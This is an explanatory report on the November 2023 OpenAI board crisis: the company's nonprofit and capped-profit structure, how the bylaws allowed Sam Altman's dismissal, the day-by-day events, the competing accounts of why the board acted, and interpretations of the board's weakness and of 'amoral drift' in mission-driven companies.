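# Lessons AI labs drew from the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

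## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a charity to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of work) for the benefit of humanity. Eight years later the charity's board still controlled OpenAI, although its business arm had taken in billions of dollars from investors. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its founders. By the night of Tuesday 21 November it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board.

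Altman had presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) contrasts this remark with what happened five months later. The board's powers and their limits depended first of all on OpenAI's unusual legal structure.

### The structure in 2023

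OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation with charitable tax status, was at the top of OpenAI's structure. (The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since 2025.) Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) filed with California's attorney general, rules out capital stock and forbids distributing income or assets to private persons. The nonprofit therefore had no shareholders, and no one could buy a vote in it.

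OpenAI's non-profit could accept gifts but could not sell equity, and it did not raise enough from gifts. *Non-profit motives*, an article on OpenAI's structure, cites the company's claim that only about $130m of the $1bn originally pledged arrived.

 

In March 2019 the founders therefore added a business beneath the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and said it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10m could take out at most $1bn. OpenAI expected lower multiples in future rounds, but a later rule change let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to *Non-profit motives*.

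By 2023 OpenAI had several corporate layers, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) describes as they stood until the reorganisation of October 2025. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and held the majority of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest, meaning a share of the profits without control. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023), which uses a structure map from late 2022, instead lists Microsoft among the owners of the holding company. Either the stake moved or one of the descriptions is simplified.

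OpenAI's investors had very little formal say in any of this. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) recounts that Microsoft had put in $13bn and that the venture capital firms Thrive, Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had also invested. None of them had a seat on the board. Mathews adds that the venture firms had bought in through tender offers, organised sales in which employees and early holders of a private company sell their equity to investors. She also found no sign of a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves. Microsoft's leverage came instead from its data centres, on which OpenAI trained and ran its models.

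In 2019, every OpenAI investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. By 2023, Mathews reports, no director could hold one. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

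### Some legal terms

A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation to put other people's interests before one's own when managing an organisation or property on their behalf. In an ordinary company, the directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders who dislike the result can vote the directors out. OpenAI's investors could not, as Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis. According to *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), by the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson, the directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable mission, even when that mission is as loose as benefiting humankind. OpenAI's Charter makes the still broader claim that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought such language may have complicated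 the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided about Altman.

Nonprofit control means that a charity has the final say over a business, including who runs it, even though other people have invested in it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware introduced PBCs in 2013, and a company must define its public purpose when it incorporates, as UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, explains. OpenAI's business became a PBC in the reorganisation of October 2025, so it was not one in 2023.

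A company can issue different classes of shares, each with its own rights to votes and money. One class may carry many votes but no claim on profits, and another the reverse. Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, relies heavily on share classes. The OpenAI nonprofit had no shares, and its directors' power came from the bylaws.

### Four votes out of six

In 2019 the nonprofit had eight directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were employees, and the other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. By the start of 2023 Karnofsky had left and Helen Toner and Will Hurd had joined, which made nine. Hoffman (a LinkedIn co-founder), Zilis (a venture capitalist) and Hurd (a former Republican congressman) left during 2023, and the board did not replace them.

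That left six directors. Altman and Brockman ran the business, and Brockman, the company's president, also chaired the board. Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outside directors were D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, also make the directors the corporation's "members", who in a nonprofit do much of what shareholders do in a for-profit corporation. (The certificate of incorporation states that the corporation has no members, and nothing in the bylaws resolves the conflict.) Only the members can elect directors, and they can remove one at any time, with or without cause. A majority of all the members can do this by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice.

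The rules are stricter when the same people act as a board. Every director must get 48 hours' notice of a board meeting, or four days' notice if it is sent by post. Without a meeting, the board can act only if every director consents in writing. But the board appoints and removes officers, including the chief executive.

Together, the rules allow a dismissal in two steps. This is a reconstruction from the bylaws, since no participant has described the mechanics in quite this way. First, four of the six sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman as directors. Altman and Brockman can object, but they are outvoted, and their membership ends when they leave the board. The remaining four are then the entire board, so their signatures are unanimous and they can dismiss the chief executive without a meeting or advance warning. Documents from the *Musk v. Altman* trial fit this account. *Mira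 Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley unanimously signed a document that ended Altman's employment. The two-step route would also explain why Brockman lost his board seat but kept his job, which puzzled people at the time. Had he remained a director, the board could not have acted in writing without his signature.

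The margin was thin. If any one of the four had refused to sign, the board would have split three to three. Four is a majority of six or seven directors but not of eight or nine, so if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would all have sided with Altman, which nobody knows, at least two of them had to leave before these four could act.

The 2016 bylaws cap the board at seven, but OpenAI had eight directors in 2019, so the members must have amended the limit or ignored it. They may have changed other provisions too. However, press accounts in November 2023 described the same rule on written consent.

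### 17 to 22 November

Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman was not on the call, according to several reports that MacLellan cites, and he heard from Sutskever soon afterwards. Within about an hour, OpenAI (2023) announced that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no particulars. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to give up the chair but stay at the company, reporting to the chief executive. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. Microsoft had received very little notice, and an investor told Mathews that shareholders had received none.

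Pressure to bring Altman back began on Saturday 18 November. Khosla Ventures, an early investor, wanted him to return but would support him "in whatever he does next", according to a timeline by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, which drew on Reuters. Some employees were considering leaving if he was not back by the end of the weekend. Tiger Global and Sequoia were negotiating privately. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had then let a deadline pass.

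On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. The talks failed. The board said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and late that evening it replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

The trial exhibits include 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours. She warned him that things looked "directionally very bad", that the board was convinced he had to go and that it wanted a new chief executive in place that night. When he asked who, she described Shear as a "rando twitch guy". The messages also show that Murati had rehired Altman while she was still interim chief executive, and that D'Angelo knew.

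On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Shear promised an inquiry into Altman's dismissal. The board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a merger, and he declined. Almost the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning, and he asked whether it was "for real this time".

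Altman's dismissal remained legally in effect after Sutskever changed sides, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still a majority of the four remaining directors. But the board could act in writing only if it was unanimous, so the three now had to either get Sutskever's signature or call a meeting and wait two days. The bylaws also allowed a quicker route. As a majority, the three could have removed Sutskever as a director in writing and without notice, just as the four had been able to remove Altman and Brockman. They could then have acted in writing with only their own signatures.

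Late on **Tuesday 21 November**, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (Good Morning America, *4 days from fired to re-hired*, 2023). It was already Wednesday on the American east coast, so some accounts date the deal to the 22nd. The new "initial" board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

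Under the bylaws, only the sitting directors could elect new ones. Investors, employees and suppliers could not appoint Taylor and Summers, so the old board had to elect its own replacements, however strong the pressure on it was.

**Wednesday 22 November and after.** Altman was back as CEO, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. On 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the arrangement to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, with Murati again chief technology officer. Microsoft, which had learned of the dismissal on 17 November only shortly before the public, gained a non-voting observer on the board (Fortune, 2023).

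### Two readings

Observers have drawn two different lessons from these events. Both depend on the distinction between formal power, which is what charters and bylaws allow a body to do, and practical power, which is what it can actually do when staff, investors and suppliers resist.

According to the weak-board interpretation, the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but not the practical power to make the dismissal last. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

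Under the legitimacy reading, the board failed because it was accountable to no one, did not adequately explain its decision and followed a poor process. Four directors, who could be voted out only by each other, removed the head of one of the world's most important AI companies. Its staff, its investors and the board's own chair found out afterwards.

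## Why did the board dismiss Sam Altman?

The directors gave hardly any reasons for dismissing Altman in November 2023. The details came out over the next two and a half years, mostly from people with a stake in how others saw the episode. Whether his return looks like a loss or a lucky outcome for the public depends partly on how good the directors' reasons were.

### The first explanations

The board published one reason for dismissing Altman. OpenAI's announcement of 17 November said he was "not consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The complaint concerned the board's oversight of the company. Directors learn about a company largely from its chief executive, and these directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. They gave no example, so outsiders could not tell whether the lapses concerned money, products, safety or relations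 among the directors.

The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board's decision was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices (reprinted in full in Axios, *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says*, 2023). He blamed a breakdown in communication, which is milder than the board's own wording and spreads the blame over both sides. Lightcap had no part in the decision, which he said had surprised everyone, and he was trying to steady a frightened workforce. But he had talked to the directors several times since the announcement, so the memo is decent evidence that they did not cite a financial scandal or a dangerous product when executives pressed them. It is weak evidence about anything they held back.

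Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied that the board dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Toner wrote on X, as quoted by Xataka On, that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Press reports on 22 November linked the dismissal to Q*, a secretive research project on mathematical reasoning that had reportedly worried some staff. In later, detailed accounts, Toner and Sutskever attributed the decision to concerns about Altman's honesty and management.

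### The WilmerHale review

Altman's return came with an investigation of his firing. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports that Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms before they chose the lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

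WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or partners. It also found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's reasons, but the summary of its findings leaves open whether the directors were right about Altman. According to WilmerHale, they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

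The best-known finding is that the board "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not mean that the board was wrong to fire him, although Gerut (2024) read it that way in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. A board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive for poor judgement or lost confidence even when nothing obliges it to. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay sceptical of Toner, suggests that "mandate" probably means "legally require", in which case the finding does not show whether the dismissal was reasonable. Some of Altman's defenders argue that lying to a board would surely require removal, so the lawyers cannot have found any lies. That may be true, but the argument relies on a guess about the standard WilmerHale applied, which the committee did not state.

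No other inquiry had such wide access to documents and to both sides. The public has only a short summary, written by a committee of a board that already employed Altman and wanted to move on. Its individual sentences are probably accurate, but the committee chose what to include and, as Gerut noted, did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. Taylor said the conclusion that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders was unanimous, which counts in Altman's favour. If he meant the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had signed the dismissal four months earlier. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have thought that reopening the fight would do more harm.

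### Toner's allegations and the company's answers

In May 2024, Toner gave the first detailed account by a former director, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board took so long to act because Altman always had a convenient excuse. Some of her examples are much stronger than others.

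First, Toner said that the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman appears to accept this. He replied that OpenAI had regarded the release as low-key research, that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed broader release plans with the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* cites a report in *The Atlantic* that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many staff, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch. The essay concludes that Altman's silence was misconduct only if he broke a rule or expectation that the board had set, and nobody has made such a rule public. That is fair to Altman, although a board with OpenAI's mission might expect to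 hear about a public release without having to ask.

Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund. She said that Altman had not told the directors he owned it, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Nobody disputes that he owned the fund. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting it in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April he no longer owned it. OpenAI's account explains why he held the fund, but not why he would have kept this from the directors. Toner's claim about how he presented himself is harder to check. He told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true, and the essay reports a search that found no public statement in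 which he denied any financial interest. Toner may have been referring to things he said in private.

She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. This is her most serious charge, given the board's purpose, but in 2024 it had the least public evidence behind it, because she named no process and produced no document.

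Toner's fourth example was an attempt to remove her from the board. In October 2023 she and two co-authors had published a research paper for policymakers, parts of which criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. The *New York Times* had reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley, when they asked her, called this "absolutely false". The *Wall Street Journal* reported more cautiously that he had left a misleading impression of another director's view. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, who may have been the directors themselves. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

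According to Toner, two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman and did not think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI. She said that they also described "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots, and that they had since played down what they told the board. Transformer took this last remark to refer to Murati. In an article for *The Economist* arguing for regulation of AI companies, Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had accused Altman of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying".

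Taylor's reply did not address the individual claims. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject, repeated WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the dismissal, and pointed out that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that the board also answered in *The Economist*, where Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant to his character, but it is weak evidence of how he treated the old board, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has every reason to be forthcoming with the new one.

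### Sutskever's memo

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company and Altman in 2024, and the lawsuit later put some of the underlying material on the record. Before that, in March 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey published an article about the dismissal in *The Wall Street Journal*, ahead of *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. When Musk's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, he asked about the article, and Sutskever said he was not familiar with it.

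According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

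The memo confirms a good part of Toner's story. The screenshots existed, and Sutskever said that most or all of them came from Murati. The memo also predates the dismissal, so it can't be an excuse the directors invented afterwards. It is much weaker evidence of what Altman did. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew that several passages were true. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, which he had heard from Murati and had not checked with Brockman.

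Eddy then turned to the memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model released in November 2023. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and he admitted that he had not really known whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. The memo suggested people the directors could talk to, including the OpenAI executive Bob McGrew, but Sutskever called the process that followed rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

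Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations against Altman. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. Sutskever is an awkward witness for both sides because he pressed for the dismissal, reversed himself within three days, and later left to found a rival company.

### The New Yorker and the trial

An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled from internal messages, documents and photographs at the board's request. They alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. The dossier evidently overlaps with the 52-page memo, since both include the accusation that he showed a consistent pattern of lying. The extra pages may be the Brockman memo, but that is a guess.

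Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the material also included memos by Dario Amodei from his time at OpenAI. Tech Brew describes one of his complaints, about Microsoft's 2019 investment. Amodei's main safety demand in the deal was a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's Charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. Amodei and Sutskever both now run competitors to OpenAI, so neither is disinterested. Still, Amodei's notes suggest that distrust of Altman went back several years and did not begin with the directors who dismissed him.

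The *Musk v. Altman* trial followed within weeks. In video testimony, Murati said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony mattered because she had earlier played down her complaints and much of Sutskever's memo depended on her. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

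Republic World reported that he had gathered evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for that long. The second version fits his deposition better, since he said there that the directors asked him for the screenshots after they had begun to talk. The jury rejected Musk's claims because Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding about why the board acted.

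### Candour and safety

In their *Economist* article, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made Altman's replacement necessary. The summary of the review is narrower. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety and the pace of development, but directors with no fears about any particular product could still have worried that Altman would not tell them the truth about the next one. The statements that WilmerHale ruled out were also limited to those made to investors, customers and partners, whereas the directors' complaint was about what Altman had told the board.

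A lie about a safety review is a matter of both candour and safety. The GPT-4 Turbo accusation and Toner's claim about inaccurate information on safety processes would both be examples, if true. The board had a public mission to protect and few independent ways of finding out what the company was doing, so distrust that might have been tolerable at an ordinary software company was more alarming at OpenAI.

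Lightcap, WilmerHale and Toner herself all contradict the popular story that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous model or to slow the company down. There is also some reason to be careful with the later accounts, which give safety more prominence than it had in November 2023. The directors could have made the connection to safety then, when it might have won them support, but they did not. Sutskever's memo is the best evidence that the connection was not simply an afterthought, because the directors had its passage about the safety board before they voted.

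### What remains disputed

- **Whether Altman lied to directors about Toner.** The directors reportedly compared notes on their conversations with him, but the notes are not public. Sutskever's deposition complicates the picture. He thought that Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had at least one real ally on the question, whatever he told the others about McCauley.
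- **What he told the board about safety.** Toner has not said which processes she meant. Sutskever's example concerns something Altman allegedly told Murati, not the board, and Sutskever had it second-hand.
- **Whether his conduct justified dismissal.** Even someone who accepts most of the accusations could think that the board should have warned him first, or investigated properly. Toner's answer is that the executives had told the directors that feedback was pointless, and that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had found out.
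- **Whether WilmerHale ever wrote a report.** In May 2024 Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had not released the report to employees, the press or the public, which assumed that there was one. Tech Brew, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that the investigation never produced a written report. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings instead, and a person involved disputed even that. The committee's summary is compatible with an oral process, since it mentions that WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers several times. The answer affects how much weight the review can bear. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* counts it in Altman's favour that at least five directors had presumably read the report and still backed him. If there was nothing to read, most of them were relying on what Taylor, Summers and the lawyers chose to tell them.

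## Was the board too weak to carry out its mission?

On the weak-board reading, the board had full legal power over the business but could not use it without wrecking the company. The business needed computing power, money and staff, and the people who could withhold them preferred Altman to the board. If this is right, more capable directors would have lost too, and any lab with a similar board has the same weakness, however well it chooses the members.

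### What the directors could do on paper

The best-supported claim is that the board had the legal power to carry out its mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would guard the brand's social mission but could not direct its money or staff. OpenAI's directors could direct the whole business, and Fried and Reiter find no legal duty that would have stopped them from harming investors. OpenAI never published the operating agreement of its for-profit company, so this finding rests on its statements to the public and to investors, whom it told to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

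At least one director thought the board had the authority to end the company. According to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die. A director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". For a charity whose purpose is safe AI, that is a defensible legal position. But the board's ultimate sanction had little force, because Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole staff, who could have continued the work at a company with no such mission.

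### What Microsoft held

Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it owned 49% of the capped-profit company, had committed up to $13bn, and owned the data centres OpenAI relied on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

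A large part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of cloud computing credits, which a lab uses up over months or years and can use only in the data centres of the company that issued them. In November 2023, Microsoft therefore probably still held part of what it had promised, although it is unclear how much.

Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, which in 2023 meant everything OpenAI had built. It could have kept selling products based on the existing models whatever happened to OpenAI, and if it had hired OpenAI's researchers, it might have continued much of the research. The board had the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but this could restrict Microsoft's access only to technology that did not exist yet.

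In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Roberto Tallarita (2023) compared Microsoft's plan to hire Altman to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that however tightly a company binds itself to a mission, its staff can take their knowledge to an employer that has made no such promise.

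Microsoft had a lot to lose as well. A collapse would have destroyed most of the value of its own 49%, and its share price had already dropped on the news of the dismissal. Altman's return to OpenAI was probably better for Microsoft than employing him, so the job offer may have been more useful as a threat than as a plan. Neither the Harvard chapter nor Fried and Reiter record any threat by Microsoft to turn off the servers. Microsoft visibly used only the offer of jobs as leverage.

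### What the investors did

Venture capital investors normally get board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights, and these give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers, including the chief executive (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). OpenAI's venture investors had bought shares without board seats or these extra rights, and they could not get their money back from the board.

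Investors could still decline to buy more shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital led a campaign to restore Altman at a time when OpenAI's staff were expecting to sell some of their shares to investors. According to the Harvard chapter, outside investors began to withdraw from such sales and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. This gave employees a personal reason to want the dismissal reversed. In February 2024, with Altman back, Thrive bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80bn, compared with $29bn the year before.

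### Whether they insisted on Altman

There is strong evidence that Microsoft and the investors preferred Altman, but it is less clear how firm that preference was. In its first public statement, on the day of the dismissal, Microsoft reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati as the new leader. Bloomberg reported the next day that Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to take Altman back. Microsoft was therefore not simply following the staff, who sent their letter later.

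Microsoft also began to push for Altman's return before the board had given outsiders a proper reason for dismissing him. It wanted a stable supplier of AI models, and his return was soon the only plan that offered one. Even Murati, the interim CEO, was working to bring him back. If she had wanted the job and publicly defended the dismissal, Microsoft might have kept to the position it took on Friday. Khosla Ventures was different because it had promised to support Altman in whatever he did next.

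The directors used the board's legal power to win terms for Altman's return, including the investigation and D'Angelo's continued place on the board. Julie Menter of Transform Finance, an organisation that promotes alternatives to ordinary company ownership, was glad that OpenAI's structure had held up under pressure, but she concluded that directors may be unable to use the power a structure gives them. The most visible concession, Altman's exclusion from the board, lasted less than four months.

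Fried and Reiter object to the word "weak" for a different reason. A powerless board could not have come close to wiping out the company and its investors in five days. The directors had enough power to destroy OpenAI but not enough to keep it running under a different CEO.

### Supervising the person who briefs you

The board also depended on others for information. A chief executive usually decides much of what directors see, because the managers who brief them report to him and an employee who goes around him takes a risk. OpenAI's three outside directors all had work elsewhere, so they needed insiders' help to check what Altman told them. Sutskever and Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, both worked under Altman.

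This made it harder to detect a problem and to act on it. The directors had chosen to work in secret, so they could not sound out Microsoft, recruit a permanent successor or prepare the senior staff without increasing the risk that someone would tell Altman. The secret held until the announcement, but the directors then had to persuade people whose reactions they had not been able to test.

The Harvard chapter suggests that the directors were too far removed from the company's daily work to anticipate how employees and Microsoft would respond. It relies mainly on Bret Taylor's remark that his role is governance, not day-to-day operations. Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so his remark is poor evidence about his predecessors. Sutskever worked among the researchers and still made the same misjudgement.

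According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), Tallarita thought that the old board may have had too many AI experts and that its members may have been too close in outlook to the people they supervised. Directors can think like the developers and still not know what is happening inside the company.

### Amoral drift

The weak-board interpretation has so far covered a single fight, while the theory of "amoral drift" is about why companies with a social purpose tend to lose it over time. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), where they applied it to companies with many small shareholders.

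In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 by a method that does $60 of damage to other people. Shareholders put some weight on that damage, between 0 (none) and 1 (as if it were their own loss), but only when they feel responsible for it. In a vote, a shareholder prefers the clean method if $100 is more than $150 minus $60 times the weight, which requires a weight above 5/6. If most shareholders care that much, the company stays clean.

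Suppose a company is worth $100 if it uses a clean method and $150 if it uses a dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and announces that anyone who refuses will be bought out later at $110. No small shareholder can change the outcome alone, so none feels responsible for it, and $120 is better than either $110 or $100. They all sell, including those who would have voted against the bid. The bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $30. Nobody has a reason to buy a dirty company and make it clean, since that would mean paying $150 for a company worth $100 afterwards. Without restrictions on takeovers, companies therefore drift only towards profit.

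Hart and Zingales added that American courts and takeover defences had largely ended such bids, so the drift might be less serious than before. They thought it could persist where directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

Neither mechanism fits OpenAI. A charity controlled the company, so nobody could launch a bid for it, and its directors knew they did not have to maximise anyone's returns. Tallarita, who first applied the idea to AI companies, argued that the profit motive still influences companies in other ways, and that no corporate planner has yet designed a structure that prevents this. Microsoft's job offer did resemble the bid in the model, because one employee refusing it would not have saved OpenAI, just as one shareholder refusing to sell does not save the clean company.

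The Harvard chapter also identifies who applies the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to restrain shareholders, then gave large equity stakes to the employees and suppliers they most needed to keep, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An employee on a plain salary, or a supplier who is owed money, wants a stable company that pays its bills. Equity gives them a reason to favour bigger risks for bigger profits, and unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving. Start-ups pay in equity because they have little cash, so the shortage of money that pushes a lab to raise capital also creates the group that can overrule its board.

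This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hart and Zingales offered a mathematical model, and the Harvard chapter applies a modified version to one episode and acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. The episode is also an awkward example because profit and mission may not have been in conflict. If the directors simply no longer trusted Altman, as WilmerHale concluded, the people who restored him did not necessarily choose money over safety.

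Slower changes at OpenAI fit the theory better. Its 2015 founding statement promised work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the mission statement that came with the 2019 restructuring left those words out. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank later made new funding conditional on the end of the profit cap, and OpenAI removed the cap in another restructuring. The nonprofit kept control, however, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, so outside enforcement can limit drift from the mission.

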